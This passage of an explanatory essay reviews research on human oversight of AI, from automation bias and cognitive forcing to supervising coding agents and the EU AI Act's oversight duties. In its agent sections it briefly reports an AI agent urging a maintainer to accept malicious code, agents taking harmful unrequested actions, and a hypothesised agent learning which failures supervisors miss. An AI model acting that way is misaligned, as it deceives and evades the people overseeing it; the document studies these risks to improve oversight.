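Other measures, which researchers call cognitive forcing, leave the advice unchanged but try to make reviewers think before accepting it. For example, reviewers might have to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, or have to ask for its advice. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues ran the best-known test of these measures, using nutrition decisions in which some of the AI's suggestions were wrong. According to *AI Watchdog*, this line of research shows that forcing measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions.

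*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often found the most effective forcing measures frustrating, complex or cumbersome. That could make them less effective at work, where a busy reviewer may learn to type anything that gets her to the next screen. Forcing measures can also fail in experiments. *AI Watchdog* cites one in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

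Veterinary radiologists in Fogliato's experiment agreed with the AI less when they answered before seeing its advice, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first made them more sceptical of the AI but no better at judging when it was right. In the dermatology experiment, some participants made a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then answered again. The others saw the AI's diagnosis before first answering, then reconsidered their answer with it hidden. The two groups' final answers were about equally accurate, among both laypeople and physicians.

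Xu, Hu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that people answer before seeing the AI's advice, and their abstract states that seeing the advice first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong. The detailed results are weaker. The researchers count a person as deferential if they answered correctly only when the AI was also correct. The share of deferential laypeople was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the advice came first, but this could be due to chance. The largest increase, 19 points, was among physicians who read written explanations. Each layperson saw only two wrong predictions, so a single lucky guess could move someone out of the deferential group.

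Kokje and colleagues compared showing people an AI's advice automatically with making them request it. They had 80 people decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right about 92.5% of the pairs. In half of the 160 trials, the AI's verdict appeared with the faces. In the other half, participants had to press a key to see it, and they did so in only 26.5% of those trials.

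Overall accuracy was about the same either way. The study's statistical model lets us estimate how the two rates changed for a typical participant and pair of faces.

| Advice | Right when the AI is wrong | Wrong when the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| Shown at once | 70% | 4.4% |
| Shown on request | 77% | 5.1% |

Having to ask for the AI's verdict seems to have protected participants from some of its errors, though that improvement on its own could be due to chance. They also got fewer answers right when the AI was right. Right verdicts were about 12 times as common as wrong ones, so the two changes almost cancel out. Much of the protection came from cases where participants never saw the verdict. When they asked for it, they followed it more readily than when it appeared automatically, and wrong verdicts misled them at least as much.

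A border agency that worries far more about impostors than about delays might still accept this trade-off. But the experiment doesn't show how often the agency's officers would ask for the AI's verdict, because online participants working for a modest fee have a different attitude to effort and risk than officers do.

### Keeping the two judgements apart

If people are bad at deciding when to follow AI advice, an organisation can stop asking them to make that decision. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and the AI judges it separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and her answer is final.

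In a yes-or-no decision, the AI's answer is overturned only if both people reject it. Suppose each person is right with probability p, and everyone's mistakes are unrelated. Then

catch rate = p × p

false override rate = (1 − p) × (1 − p)

With p at 70%, the two people catch 49% of the AI's errors and overturn 9% of its right answers. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the procedure gets 82.6% of decisions right, more than the AI or either person would alone. The pair's catch rate is 5.4 times its false override rate, compared with 2.3 times for one person who ignores the AI, because requiring two rejections prevents a much larger share of bad overrides than of good ones. But if the AI erred in less than about 15% of cases, using its answers alone would be more accurate.

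Real mistakes are related, so Berger and colleagues tried the procedure on data from earlier experiments. The ten datasets contained more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people and used the answers those people had given without advice to work out what the procedure would have decided. They then compared these decisions with the answers people gave after seeing the AI's advice.

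The procedure did better in all ten sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The cases where the first person and the AI disagreed show why.

| Disagreement | One person with AI advice | Independent second person |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: share of decisions that side with it | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: share of decisions that reject it | 80% | 47% |

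People who had already formed an opinion mostly kept it, whether or not the AI was right. A second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, accepted the AI's correct answers twice as often, but rejected its wrong answers less than half the time. Out of 100 cases, the AI was right and the first person wrong in about 21, while the first person was right and the AI wrong in 13. The procedure therefore corrected about eight wrong decisions and reversed about four right ones.

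It improved overall accuracy but let more of the AI's errors through. Across all cases, decisions were 10.4 points more accurate than with ordinary advice when the AI was right, and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. Accuracy rose overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. At that rate, the harm would cancel out the benefit if accepting an AI error did about three times as much harm as needlessly overriding correct advice.

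The procedure also used more human labour. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, while the person with AI advice worked alone, so some of the gain may come from having another opinion. Berger and colleagues suggest saving senior staff for the disagreements. People did worse under this procedure than with ordinary advice when the person who broke the tie was among the least accurate third.

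The procedure was usually still more accurate when the ordinary advice came with explanations. In 16 comparisons with explained advice, it was clearly more accurate in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. All three losses came from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Unaided, they were right only 51% of the time, which is close to guessing, so even two people together couldn't correct the AI.

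No organisation used the procedure in its live work for this study. In a real hospital, the second doctor would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed about the case, and she might read it more carefully or try to guess which of them said what. The procedure would also miss cases in which the first person and the AI made the same mistake, because only disagreements get a second review.

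## Can people supervise AI systems that act for them or know more than they do?

The hybrid confirmation tree requires people who can work out the answer without the AI. When an AI agent has spent an hour writing a program, the person checking it usually has no independent version to compare it with. Supervision is also harder when the AI knows more about the subject than the person checking its work.

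### What changes when the AI does the work

A GP who sees a risk score has one number to judge. A programmer who asks an agent to add a payment page to a website may have to approve dozens of commands while it works, and then receives hundreds of lines of finished code. Each command can look reasonable even when the overall plan is wrong, and the page can pass a quick test but still charge some customers twice.

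Errors also accumulate. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, makes a serious mistake in 1% of them, and never corrects itself. It has a 37% chance of finishing without a mistake (0.99 to the power of 100). A supervisor who checks every step and catches 40% of the mistakes raises that chance to only 55%. Real agents often test and correct their work, but one mistake can also spoil the steps after it. If an agent misunderstands the request at the start, it may do every later step well and still complete the wrong task.

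AI agents sometimes take actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions taken by agents using its Claude models were irreversible. Claude itself classified the actions, about a million in all, and Anthropic had only a limited view of its customers' systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that a supervisor must be able to recognize that something is wrong and have the power to stop it. Someone who reads a summary after the agent has finished may understand the problem too late to prevent it.

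Several findings about single recommendations probably apply to agents too. People easily miss errors that are rare and tedious to look for, whatever the work. A supervisor who relies on the agent's own reports is in much the same position as Sele and Chugunova's participants, who had no extra information to judge the recommendations by.

Other findings are harder to apply to AI agents. Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first answer towards the AI's, but an agent's supervisor seldom has a first answer. Having the supervisor form a judgement independently of the agent's would often mean doing the whole task twice. There is also little evidence on how often supervisors stop an agent that was doing the right thing.

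### How often people approve and interrupt coding agents

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for approval before each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect supervisor would have the same rate if 3% of requests were bad. Users' settings are better evidence that many don't want to approve every step. About 62% had at some point switched off permission requests or set the program to skip them for certain commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

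Experienced users give the agent more freedom. In the February data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, and the median lasted about 45 seconds.)

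Anthropic suggests that experienced users switch from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though people who approve each action have less need to interrupt because they can refuse it. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors, so the interruption rate doesn't measure how often people catch them. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

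People also seem to supervise complex work less closely. They were involved in some way in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in highly complex ones. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused for user input more often than users interrupted it, so some of the supervision depended on the agent detecting its own uncertainty.

### Dangerous commands among routine ones

To measure how many bad requests people catch, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The researchers also gave these commands to "auto mode", an automated check that blocks risky actions without asking the user. The figures in the table are calculated from the published totals.

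| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of those commands when they appeared early in a session, but about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue or habit, although testers who reached 50 requests may have been less careful from the start.

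People would also have added little as a second check after the automated one. Of the 116 commands that the automated check allowed, testers blocked only six, or about 5%. People might do better if the automated check handled routine requests and they saw only a few doubtful ones, but the experiment didn't test this.

Anthropic ran the experiment and published it to justify making auto mode the default, so independent researchers should repeat it. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic didn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the automated check blocked in this experiment, so their false override rates are unknown.

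Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence, because users chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves, and the two groups may have been doing different work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

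The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests are not a safe way to supervise agents, but points out that the automated check still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands. An organisation that removes the requests therefore needs another protection against the commands that the check misses.

### Mistakes in finished work

Mistakes in finished work can be harder to find than a dangerous command, which is visible in the request. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found this in *Looks Fine to Me*, a study in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks didn't detect.

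Participants readily noticed defects that made a check fail but often missed those that didn't, even though they felt highly confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one person said they didn't follow much of what the agent was doing "unless it is not working". People who supervise this way offer little protection against errors that cause no visible failure.

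Giving supervisors a fuller record of the agent's work may not help much. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that uses a web browser and displays its plan, its actions and screenshots. Participants in one task used it to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again, but 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart contained only two.

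The researchers then built a new display that showed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster with it (g = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). They were also more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error (g = 0.85). People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. Each of the three studies had only 12 participants, so they could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. Still, the results resemble those for written explanations, which can make advice more convincing without making its errors easier to find.

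### More code than people can review

Reviewers can't catch errors in work they never see. In June 2025, the technology chief of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output with AI. Programmers there submit each change as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before it is added to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

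The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company also had more developers by then, so total volume was 3.1 times as high. The number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
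| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the growth in code that nobody checked, because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 earlier pull requests, 11 had no human review. At the later volume there would be 310, and about 99 would have no human review. That is about a ninefold increase, while the number of pull requests that people commented on rose from 39 to about 65.

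The share of pull requests that the company merged into its code fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share that were "reverts", which undo an earlier change, stayed about the same, declining slightly. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would probably have had to undo far more changes if weaker review had let through many obvious faults.

It isn't evidence that reviewers still caught as many errors, because a developer reverts a change only after somebody has noticed a problem with it. Suppose that 5% of changes are defective throughout. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

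| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Defective changes | 50 | 155 |
| Caught in review | 30 | 31 |
| Noticed later and reverted | 10 | 31 |
| Never noticed | 10 | 93 |
| Revert rate | 1% | 1% |

The revert rate is the same in both columns, even though the catch rate in review falls from 60% to 20% and the number of unnoticed defects rises ninefold. This could happen if developers understood less of the code and so recognised fewer of its faults. A flat revert rate could also mean that the AI wrote better code, or that AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He and colleagues looked for such repairs and found no sign that bug fixes were especially common in the two weeks after an AI-written change, but they couldn't match fixes to the files that had changed.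 To measure how many errors reviewers miss, the company would need to plant some or have experts re-examine a random sample of approved changes.

The people who did review AI-written code gave it some scrutiny. After the researchers adjusted for the author, month and size of each change, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review.

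Studies of open-source software, which volunteers and companies develop in public, also give mixed results. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI were closed without any explicit review. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five coding agents attracted more comments, on average, than those written by people. These findings are compatible because a few long discussions can raise the average even if most pull requests get no review. People do sometimes stop serious harm. In a test that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, the maintainer of an open-source project rejected malicious code that an AI agent had urged them to accept.

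Companies that build AI face the same shortage of reviewers. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that reviewers of leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per line as the volume of code grew. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose that independent auditors pick pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI. If those people couldn't, work on that part would stop until they could. The proposal is untested, but unlike a count of approvals, it would at least measure whether anybody understands the work.

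### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with time. Someone who uses an agent must pursue her own goal, follow the agent's plan and judge whether each action is safe, all at once. The more work she hands over, the less she practises the skills she needs to judge it. Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that a more capable machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare occasions when she has to take over.

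They also describe a feedback loop that could arise when developers use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. A tired supervisor may approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so training would reward that style instead of correct work. Later versions would then be even easier to approve without checking their work carefully. An agent could also learn which failures supervisors rarely notice.

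Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. Anthropic's experiment, which the company published separately, supports the claim that people approve more carelessly as requests pile up. For the loss of skill, Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. That is good evidence about learners, but it doesn't show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have. The feedback loop is still a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues make it plausible by citing research in which people preferred AI models that flattered them, but they don't show the loop happening with a deployed agent.

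They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a person can look at a search result before using it, whereas an agent needs permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more gives the objection some support. That support would be much stronger if those users also caught more errors, but nobody can tell from the published figures whether they do.

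Mitchell and colleagues propose grouping related actions into one review, having people regularly do the task without AI, and planting known errors in an agent's output. Planting errors would be especially useful because it would let an organisation directly measure what share of them its supervisors catch. Supervisors who start missing the errors could take a break or move to other work. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees.

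### When the AI knows more than its supervisor

A rested and attentive supervisor may still lack the knowledge to tell whether an AI is right. Researchers who study "scalable oversight" look for ways that people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise more capable AI. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that tested some simple methods.

In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 (a language model from 2023), and could then change their answer. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that, when they asked the model directly, it answered three of each participant's four correctly.

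Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. They ended up with the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, a catch rate of 37.5%. Their overall score implies that they also rejected about 18% of its right answers. Their catch rate was therefore about twice their rate of rejecting right answers, but with a model that errs this often, it would have had to be three times as high for them to match the model's accuracy.

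Skilful questioning explains only some of the 72 successes. In 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, though it had got the question wrong earlier. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from what it told them. The other 12 involved luck, slips or outside knowledge. A more capable model may contradict itself less often, which would make this kind of questioning harder.

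Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were more accurate than the other participants when the model's own answer was wrong, though this finding came from an exploratory analysis. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom answered 48 questions each on similar subjects. For each question, they read an answer and argument from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

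The lists didn't help. People with them were right 73% of the time, and people without them were right 74% of the time. A separate group of ten, who did the research without any AI, also averaged 73%. Two of those ten scored close to 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers did, but the group is too small to show that seeing those answers kept the 106 from doing better.

AI help can steer a judge by influencing what she checks. In one question, the judge had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" from two sentences that differed by a single word. GPT-4 sensibly suggested looking up both versions of that word, but it also suggested checking the phrase for "At the funeral, I", which was identical in both sentences. Someone who confirmed that phrase might have felt more confident in GPT-4's answer without learning anything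 about which sentence was better. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help a non-expert.

A useful check can still make a judge more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and each of its wrong answers contains nine true claims and one false one. A judge who checks three claims at random in a wrong answer has a 70% chance of missing the false one. If all three claims are true, she should raise her confidence in the answer from 75% to about 81%, which takes her further from the truth if the answer is wrong. But she finds the false claim in the other 30% of wrong answers and rejects them, so her average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 57%.

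In the experiment, people's confidence in the AI's wrong answers rose on average after their research, even among those who earned $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. Misleading or difficult sources could also have contributed. The research was still of some use, because participants moved towards the AI's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right.

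These results are less encouraging than those of a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants did worse on factual questions after longer conversations. People may have succeeded by answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. That is a sensible way to combine their knowledge with the model's, but it stops working when the AI knows everything the person does.

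In another method, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. In several experiments, such debates helped judges more than a single AI adviser did, but the researchers made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. An adviser that gives its own best answer and is usually right is harder to improve on. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any such method had done better than people who consulted a leading model that gave its own best answer.

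## What do laws ask of a human supervisor, and does the evidence support it?

The European Union's AI Act requires human supervision of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that covers certain uses in hiring, education, credit scoring, medicine and public administration. It gives separate duties to the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The system must enable its supervisors to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse any output, and stop the system. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias,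 which the article names. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign supervision to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch or requires anyone to measure the share they do catch.

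As of October 2026, these duties don't yet apply, because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

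### "Meaningful" involvement under data-protection law

The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives organisations a reason to involve a person in decisions. Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A bank could try to avoid this rule by having a clerk sign whatever its software decides.

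European data-protection regulators tried to prevent this with guidelines they adopted in 2018. Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful rather than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

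It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether human involvement is meaningful. For example, users of RisCanvi, a Catalan tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, almost always agree with it. They could be approving its results automatically, or they could be reviewing them carefully and finding that the tool is good.

### Does awareness of automation bias help?

The requirement to keep supervisors aware of automation bias has little experimental support. General warnings did little to reduce overreliance, and physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when given altered chatbot suggestions.

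The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts, cites early evidence suggesting that reliance on AI tools can encourage automation bias. This evidence supports the Act's concern about automation bias, but it doesn't support the Act's assumption that awareness of the bias will help.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that the law places the duty to enable awareness on providers, when automation bias also depends on a system's design and the setting in which people use it. A provider can describe the bias in a manual, but it can't control how many cases a hospital gives each doctor. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. An inspector can check that training took place, but can't easily check whether a supervisor is still aware of the bias months later.

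Article 14's requirement that supervisors understand the system's limitations is more promising, because in a few experiments, telling people how an AI typically fails helped them find its errors.

### Authority to override

A supervisor who can't override the AI can't correct its errors, so the Act is right to require this power. But people with the power often use it badly. The participants who could change predictions of students' maths results made the predictions slightly worse, and most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they could overrule.

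Formal authority to overrule an AI may also be hard to use in practice. The Allegheny call workers needed a manager's approval to overrule a mandatory flag, and legal worries can make a doctor follow up an alarm she doubts. A deployer could give its staff an override button, as Article 14 envisages, but discourage them from using it by questioning every override and no approvals.

For remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd, Article 14 also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer would reject 40% of false matches and 5% of true ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. Adding the second reviewer would cut the share of false matches that get through from 60% to 36% (0.6 × 0.6). It would also lower the share of true matches confirmed from 95% to about 90%.

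This rule is sensible where a false match could do serious harm. Its benefit would be smaller in practice, because a face that misleads one reviewer will often mislead the other, and both would know that the system had proposed a match. EU or national law can also waive the rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could have especially serious consequences.

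### Competence and time

The evidence for requiring competence is better. Radiologists with more experience lost less accuracy when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI. But competence at a job doesn't guarantee competence at supervising an AI that does it. Wrong suggestions still misled very experienced mammogram readers, and the better bail judges were no more experienced than the others. Competent supervisors will also be harder to find as AI improves, especially for work that few people could do or check themselves.

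Neither article mentions time, although a regulator could reasonably count it as part of the "necessary support" that deployers owe their supervisors. Competence and authority don't help when nobody reviews the work, as with the growing share of unreviewed code at the software company whose engineers doubled their output. But more time doesn't always help, as the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers at length showed.

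### The Commission's test with recruiters and bankers

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would prevent discrimination by an AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in full in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) and more briefly in a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

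In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which served as their job performance. They also received a loan of 100 points, which tripled in value, and chose how much to give back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. A "generic" AI used the applicants' age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" AI left out the last two. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

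That summer, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third worked without AI, a third saw the fair AI's grades, and a third saw the generic AI's grades. The last group read beforehand that relying on their AI might lead them to discriminate. They could also see how it graded each applicant's gender and nationality.

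By the study's estimates, professionals working alone chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. German professionals chose an Italian over a similar German about 44% of the time, while Italians had almost no preference between the two.

The generic AI moved choices towards men and Germans. The conference paper reports that this produced an overall bias against women, but the full report's detailed analysis finds such a bias only among male professionals. The full report concludes that the AI's preference for men partly offset the professionals' preference for women. With the fair AI, the overall gender preference disappeared, but German professionals still favoured Germans.

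Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight doesn't prevent discrimination by a biased AI. The professionals followed the generic, biased AI as readily as the fair one and rated it just as fair, even though they had read a warning about it. But no group received the generic AI's advice without the warning, so the experiment can't show whether the warning had any effect.

The professionals also hardly followed either AI. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Their choices were therefore probably much less biased than the generic AI's recommendations, though the researchers don't report how much discrimination the AI would have caused alone. If the professionals did reduce its bias, they did so by ignoring most of its advice, good and bad. The table shows what they lost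 by doing this.

| | Loan repaid by chosen applicants | Loan repaid by applicants the AI recommended | Sums done by chosen applicants | Sums done by applicants the AI recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | – | 59.1 | – |
| Generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

The professionals did no better with an AI than without one, and those working alone did no better than chance. The AIs' advantage is probably exaggerated, because the researchers trained them on the same 528 people they then graded. Still, the generic AI gave the more profitable advice, and the professionals earned money for picking productive or trustworthy applicants, not for choosing fairly. An employer who rewards staff the same way gives them a reason to accept discriminatory advice.

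Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest that this pressure exists at work too. They saw themselves as representing their employer and didn't want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and wanted to know how their decisions had turned out. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

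### Green's case against oversight rules

Ineffective supervision could be worse than none if it leads people to accept an AI they would otherwise reject. Green argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), based on a survey of 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies give false reassurance. A government can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. When the algorithm causes harm, that official takes the blame instead of the people who chose or built it.

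Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned supervision works. The public would then review the agency's case. Walter (2023) similarly argues in a policy brief that organisations should use human overseers only where they have been shown to prevent harm. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, he complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once somebody is checking the AI's work.

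The experiments mostly support Green's claim that people are unreliable supervisors, though the Allegheny call workers are an important exception. His claim about false reassurance is harder to test because it concerns politics, but it has some indirect support. Customers of the German savings bank followed investment advice more closely when a banker was involved, although the banker hadn't improved the advice's average quality. His claim about blame is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

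His proposal would also demand a lot of agencies, which would often have to run trials with their own staff and cases because laboratory results may not carry over. That effort seems justified for an algorithm used to decide who gets benefits or goes to jail, but it may be too much for one that sorts routine letters.

### What accuracy figures leave out

Defenders of human review can reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. A reviewer can explain a decision and be held responsible for it, and someone affected by it can argue with her. She may also know things about a family or neighbourhood that no database contains.

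The argument from local knowledge is partly about accuracy, because a reviewer whose knowledge helps her correct the AI should catch a larger share of its errors. Additional information seems to have helped the call workers do this, but not most of the bail judges.

Accountability can have value even if it never corrects an error, because it gives an injured person somebody to question. But it is unfair to hold a supervisor responsible for an error she had no realistic chance of finding. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they are unable to prevent.

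The right to challenge a decision is the strongest part of the reply. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises oversight research for concentrating on the professional who uses the AI, and argues that it also matters whether the person subject to the decision can understand and question it. An applicant appealing a loan refusal can point out that the bank has confused her with someone else. The reviewer then has new information and a reason to doubt the decision, which a clerk checking hundreds of recommendations usually lacks.

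Article 26 makes appeals easier by requiring deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. But appeals can't replace other checks, because many people won't have the time or confidence to appeal, and people who benefit from a mistake have little reason to.

### How to check that supervision works

Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by whether it makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. They describe three ways a supervisor can do this, each more demanding than the last: taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits, finding and correcting its errors, or working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone.

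Under this standard, an organisation would have to estimate how much harm would have occurred without its supervisors, and include any harm the supervisors' mistakes caused. Counting how often they intervene wouldn't be enough. Planting errors and having experts check a sample of decisions would help with the estimate. So would the logs that Article 26 requires, if they recorded both the AI's recommendation and the final decision.

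Gaube and colleagues also recommend more than one level of supervision. A radiologist might correct individual reports, while someone else watches for a gradual decline in the AI's accuracy and a compliance officer checks that the hospital follows the rules. Someone who monitors results over weeks could also notice an imbalance like the one in Jobindex's recommendations.

Regulators still have to decide how to test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that supervisors have relevant experience, have read about the system's faults and are free to reject its advice. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals who used the generic AI met all three conditions but followed its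 advice as readily as others followed the fair AI's.
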